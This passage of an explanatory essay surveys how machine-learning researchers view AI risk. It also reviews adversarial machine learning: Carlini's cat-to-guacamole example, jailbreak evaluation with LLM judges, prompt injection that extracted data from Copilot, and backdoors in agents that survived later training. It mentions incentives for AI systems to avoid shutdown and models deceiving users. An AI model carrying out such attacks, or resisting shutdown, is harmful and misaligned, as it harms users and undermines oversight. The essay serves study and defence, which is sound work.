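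Both men had reason to prefer their old opinion, since the new one cast doubt on their life's work. This makes their change of mind more credible, but it can't settle the question, because LeCun had the same expertise, saw the same chatbots, and was not convinced.

### Conversations with 97 researchers

Before ChatGPT appeared, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, tried to find out what ordinary AI researchers thought and whether a conversation could change their minds. Gates interviewed 97 of them in February and March 2022. According to Gates's *Interviews*, 92 were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences, and the remaining five came through recommendations. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022) describes the first 11 interviews, which took place on Zoom and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates paid the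 participants.

Gates presented two arguments for concern, first that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and second that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. About three quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. The researchers were split on both arguments. At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 95 who discussed the first argument called it valid. Others expected normal development and testing to solve the problem, or assumed that governments and leading companies were already dealing with it, much as data scientists had assumed that the security team would protect their models.

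Five to six months later, 51% reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of it. These are high figures for one conversation, but people may tell a friendly interviewer what they think the interviewer wants to hear, and a "lasting effect" need not mean more worry. There was also no comparison group, so the news about AI that spring and summer could have caused some of the effect. Gates also skipped questions when people seemed frustrated or unpersuaded. For example, 24 of 58 people said they had changed their minds about something during the interview, but Gates had tended not to ask those who were unlikely to say yes.

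Gates came to think that established researchers have settled views and need a real dialogue, and that the relationship between the two people talking matters as well as the arguments. Persuading researchers this way is slow, and 50-minute conversations with 10,000 conference authors would take more than 8,000 hours.

### Eight readings

Written material reaches more people, so Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, had about 28 conference authors rate eight introductions to AI safety. These participants rated each one on a seven-point scale for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it, and how informative it was.

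The academic researchers preferred technical pieces by machine-learning researchers. They rated Jacob Steinhardt's "More is Different for AI" highest and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI lowest. In their comments, they asked for empirical evidence and disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear. Gates and Burns noted that some of the lowest-rated pieces were favourites among people already worried about AI.

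The ranking is a poor guide to which pieces persuade researchers. Gates and Burns didn't ask whether a piece had changed anyone's mind. Steinhardt's posts hardly mention existential risk, so the researchers may have liked them best because they found the least to disagree with. Everyone read the pieces in the same order and could see who had written them. The participants also knew that Gates, whose own talk came second, was running the survey. The top two scores were close. Steinhardt's posts averaged 5.7 for how much people liked them and Gates's talk averaged 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. A reader calculated that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 29% of the time.

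### What 111 experts knew

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) measured opinions before and after reading, which Gates and Burns had not done. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, and about 9% worked on AI safety.

He first asked how well they knew certain terms. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. In the detailed results, 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The abstract instead gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.

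| Concept | Share who had never heard of it or only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Markov random fields (a standard kind of statistical model) | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization (choosing the model with the fewest errors on the training data) | 43% |

The last two rows make the first three less shocking. More than 40% of these experts barely recognized the names of two established ideas in their own field, and some must have used empirical risk minimization for years without calling it that. People can likewise understand the argument about staying switched on without knowing its name, and 51% agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AI.

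Field found that people who knew the safety terms were less sceptical. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed with LeCun's point that people can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. He suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But the correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since worried people have more reason to read about safety. The sample also included safety researchers, who know the terms from their work and chose that work partly because they were worried.

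His experiment gave each person one of four texts at random. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got that far in the survey, or about 22 per text. With answers that vary as much as these did (a standard deviation of about 1.2 on a five-point scale), a comparison of two groups' opinions after reading has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least

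$$2.8 \times 1.2 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{22}} \approx 1 \text{ point}$$

Few people change their answers by a full point after five minutes of reading. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive, but the experiment was still too small to show that the texts had no effect.

Of the experts who responded, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% also thought those risks were generally overstated. The response rate was only 10%, so the 77% is uncertain. If people who agreed were twice as likely to answer the email as everyone else, the true share would be about 63%.

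All three studies were about the future of AI. None covered whether researchers believed present models were easy to attack, or whether seeing an attack would change their minds, so the studies are little help in working out how to argue for AI security in the older sense.

### Cats and guacamole

People who study attacks on machine learning have their own meetings. The AISec workshop has run alongside a large computer security conference since 2008, and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, began in 2023. These meetings give the subject academic standing, but most attendees already think it matters. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization, runs alignment workshops that bring in people from neighbouring fields.

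Nicholas Carlini, who had led the study of poisoned web datasets, spoke at one of these workshops around 2024. In the talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he introduced himself as a computer security person who probably knew less about alignment than almost anyone else in the room. He showed a photograph that a network correctly labelled as a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a barely visible change to the image, the network labelled it as guacamole with 99% confidence.

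Carlini said that making a classifier label a cat as guacamole "is not a real threat" because nobody is going to do it. He thought it mattered because it pointed to a fundamental weakness in machine-learning models, which an attacker can make fail almost at will. Researchers had made very limited progress on a problem that any five-year-old can solve, despite writing over 9,000 papers in ten years.

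Carlini gave the example of a defence that researchers had published that year at a top security conference. Their model classified 92% of small test pictures correctly. When he ran the researchers' own attack on it, the accuracy rose to about 100% on the pictures he tried. That made no sense, since an attack changes each picture in the direction that should increase the model's errors. He changed one character in the code to reverse the direction, and the accuracy fell to 5%.

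The accuracy of the best defences under attack had also levelled off. Around 2020 it seemed to be climbing steadily, and at that rate it would have reached about 90% by the time of the talk. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini put the accuracy of typical defences at 50% to 70%. To an attacker, he said, 70% means "try 4 times and probably 1 of them works". If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

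Carlini warned the alignment researchers that their problem was harder than the one with image models. An image is either misclassified or not, but nobody has a formula for deciding whether a chatbot's answer is a usable recipe for a bomb. He could find out within two days whether a defence for image models worked, and he didn't think anyone could do the same for a language model. He advised them to choose problems that didn't require solving adversarial examples first.

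### From toy problems to real ones, and back

Carlini had himself urged researchers to move beyond toy problems. In a 2021 talk, *Adversarial attacks that matter*, he judged well-known attacks by whether they contained new ideas, worked on a real system and had a realistic threat model. Most failed at least one of these tests. He proposed content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers as better targets, partly because researchers would have to drop convenient assumptions to attack them. Someone attacking a malware detector, for example, can hardly query it and doesn't know which features it measures, and the usual limit on changes to each pixel is meaningless for malware.

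Chatbots then gave the field real systems with hundreds of millions of users. But Rando, Zhang, Carlini and a colleague argue that this made progress even harder to measure. In the title of their 2025 position paper, they claim that adversarial machine learning for language models "Is Not Making Any Progress".

They argue that the old problems at least had clear rules. The attacker could change each pixel by at most, say, 8 steps out of 255, and succeeded if the model mislabelled the image. A jailbreaker can type anything, and whether the attack succeeded is a matter of opinion. Researchers therefore often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, which can make a defence look better than it is. Suppose that a chatbot gives 100 harmful answers and the judge flags 80 of them. A defence that uses a similar model as a filter blocks those 80. The judge rates the other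 20 as harmless, so the defence gets a perfect score even though they still get through. Companies also update their chatbots without announcing it, so another researcher may be unable to repeat the test.

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their view. One is that research looks messier because the field is finally working on real security. Another is that newer models are clearly harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but say that resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved.

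Their advice is compatible with Carlini's earlier call. They see two good reasons to study attacks: to expose a danger in a real system, or to understand machine learning better. For the first, they accept a vague definition of harm if the danger is clear and immediate. For the second, they recommend small, exact problems like the one with the cat. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) had already listed real attackers as only one reason to test a model, along with learning its worst-case behavior and measuring the progress of machine learning.

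### When does a harmless failure predict a harmful one?

An attack causes harm only if the model fails, the failure gets past the rest of the system, and somebody wants to cause it:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{fails}) \times P(\text{gets through} \mid \text{fails}) \times P(\text{someone tries} \mid \text{would get through})$$

The cat example is evidence about the first factor only. Suppose a sceptic gives the three factors probabilities of 10%, 10% and 5%, and a demonstration persuades him to raise the first to 90%. His estimate of the risk rises ninefold, but only from 0.05% to 0.45%. He can therefore accept all of Carlini's claims about the cat example and still spend his money elsewhere.

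The demonstration is good evidence for the first factor. The attacker chooses which wrong label the model gives, and the method works the same way for "guacamole" as for "speed limit". Researchers later fooled sign classifiers and detectors. But when others tried three such attacks on four recent cars, nearly all the combinations of attack and car failed, for reasons that experiments on cat images could not have revealed.

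Prompt injection is a better argument for toy demonstrations, because a harmless failure predicted a serious one. In 2022, pranksters used it to embarrass the owner of a Twitter bot. The weakness came from the way language models read text, so it remained when companies gave such models access to email, and researchers then used it to extract confidential data from Microsoft's Copilot.

Testing a harmless version of a poisoning attack can lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate how well a dangerous version would survive later training. Rando and colleagues note that developers train models explicitly against harmful behaviour, so a backdoor that produces gibberish might survive training that would remove a dangerous one. In the 2026 experiments, however, the dangerous backdoor in agents survived later training far better than the mild preference for one company over another.

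Carlini also used the cat to argue about accidents. He said that if an attacker tries and fails to make a model deceive its user, the model won't do it by chance either. That is reasonable, provided the attacker has searched well. But a successful attack, while it shows that a failure exists, is weak evidence of how often ordinary users will run into it, because a deliberate change can have far more effect than a random one of the same size.

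Toy problems are most reliable for testing defences. Rando and colleagues call resistance to tiny changes "necessary" but "not sufficient" for real security. An attacker who can make any change to a picture can also make tiny ones, so a defence that fails against tiny changes will fail against him. This applies to someone uploading a file to a content filter, but not to a vandal with stickers, who can't adjust each pixel in a car's camera image.

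### Why benchmark papers are easier to write

A benchmark gives researchers a public set of pictures, an agreed limit on the attacker and a single score to beat. A student can finish the experiment on a university computer, and a reviewer can see at once whether the score went up. Testing real products can mean borrowing cars or negotiating with a manufacturer, and most of the attacks may then fail. Unsurprisingly, only a fifth of the 88 papers reviewed by Apruzzese and colleagues included an experiment on a real system.

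Checking other people's work brings fewer rewards. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Carlini said that, up to about 2024, papers he had co-written had probably broken more defences for image classifiers than all other papers combined. He attributed this mostly to enjoying the work. One defence from a top security conference took him an hour or two to break. The people who know how easy this is, he said, "are not going to write the papers and say it's easy". If so, a weak defence can pass peer review and stay in the literature for years, and a company that adopts it will wrongly believe it is protected.

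None of these researchers measured how much the wish to publish affects the choice of problem, and some researchers would choose benchmarks anyway because exact problems suit their questions. Rando and colleagues propose that each paper state whether it addresses real security or scientific understanding, and that reviewers judge it accordingly. A paper on real security would then have to show a clear danger to someone, and a scientific one would need a problem exact enough for others to repeat the test. A paper that reports one more jailbreak of a chatbot that has since changed, and uses another chatbot to score it, would have trouble meeting either standard.
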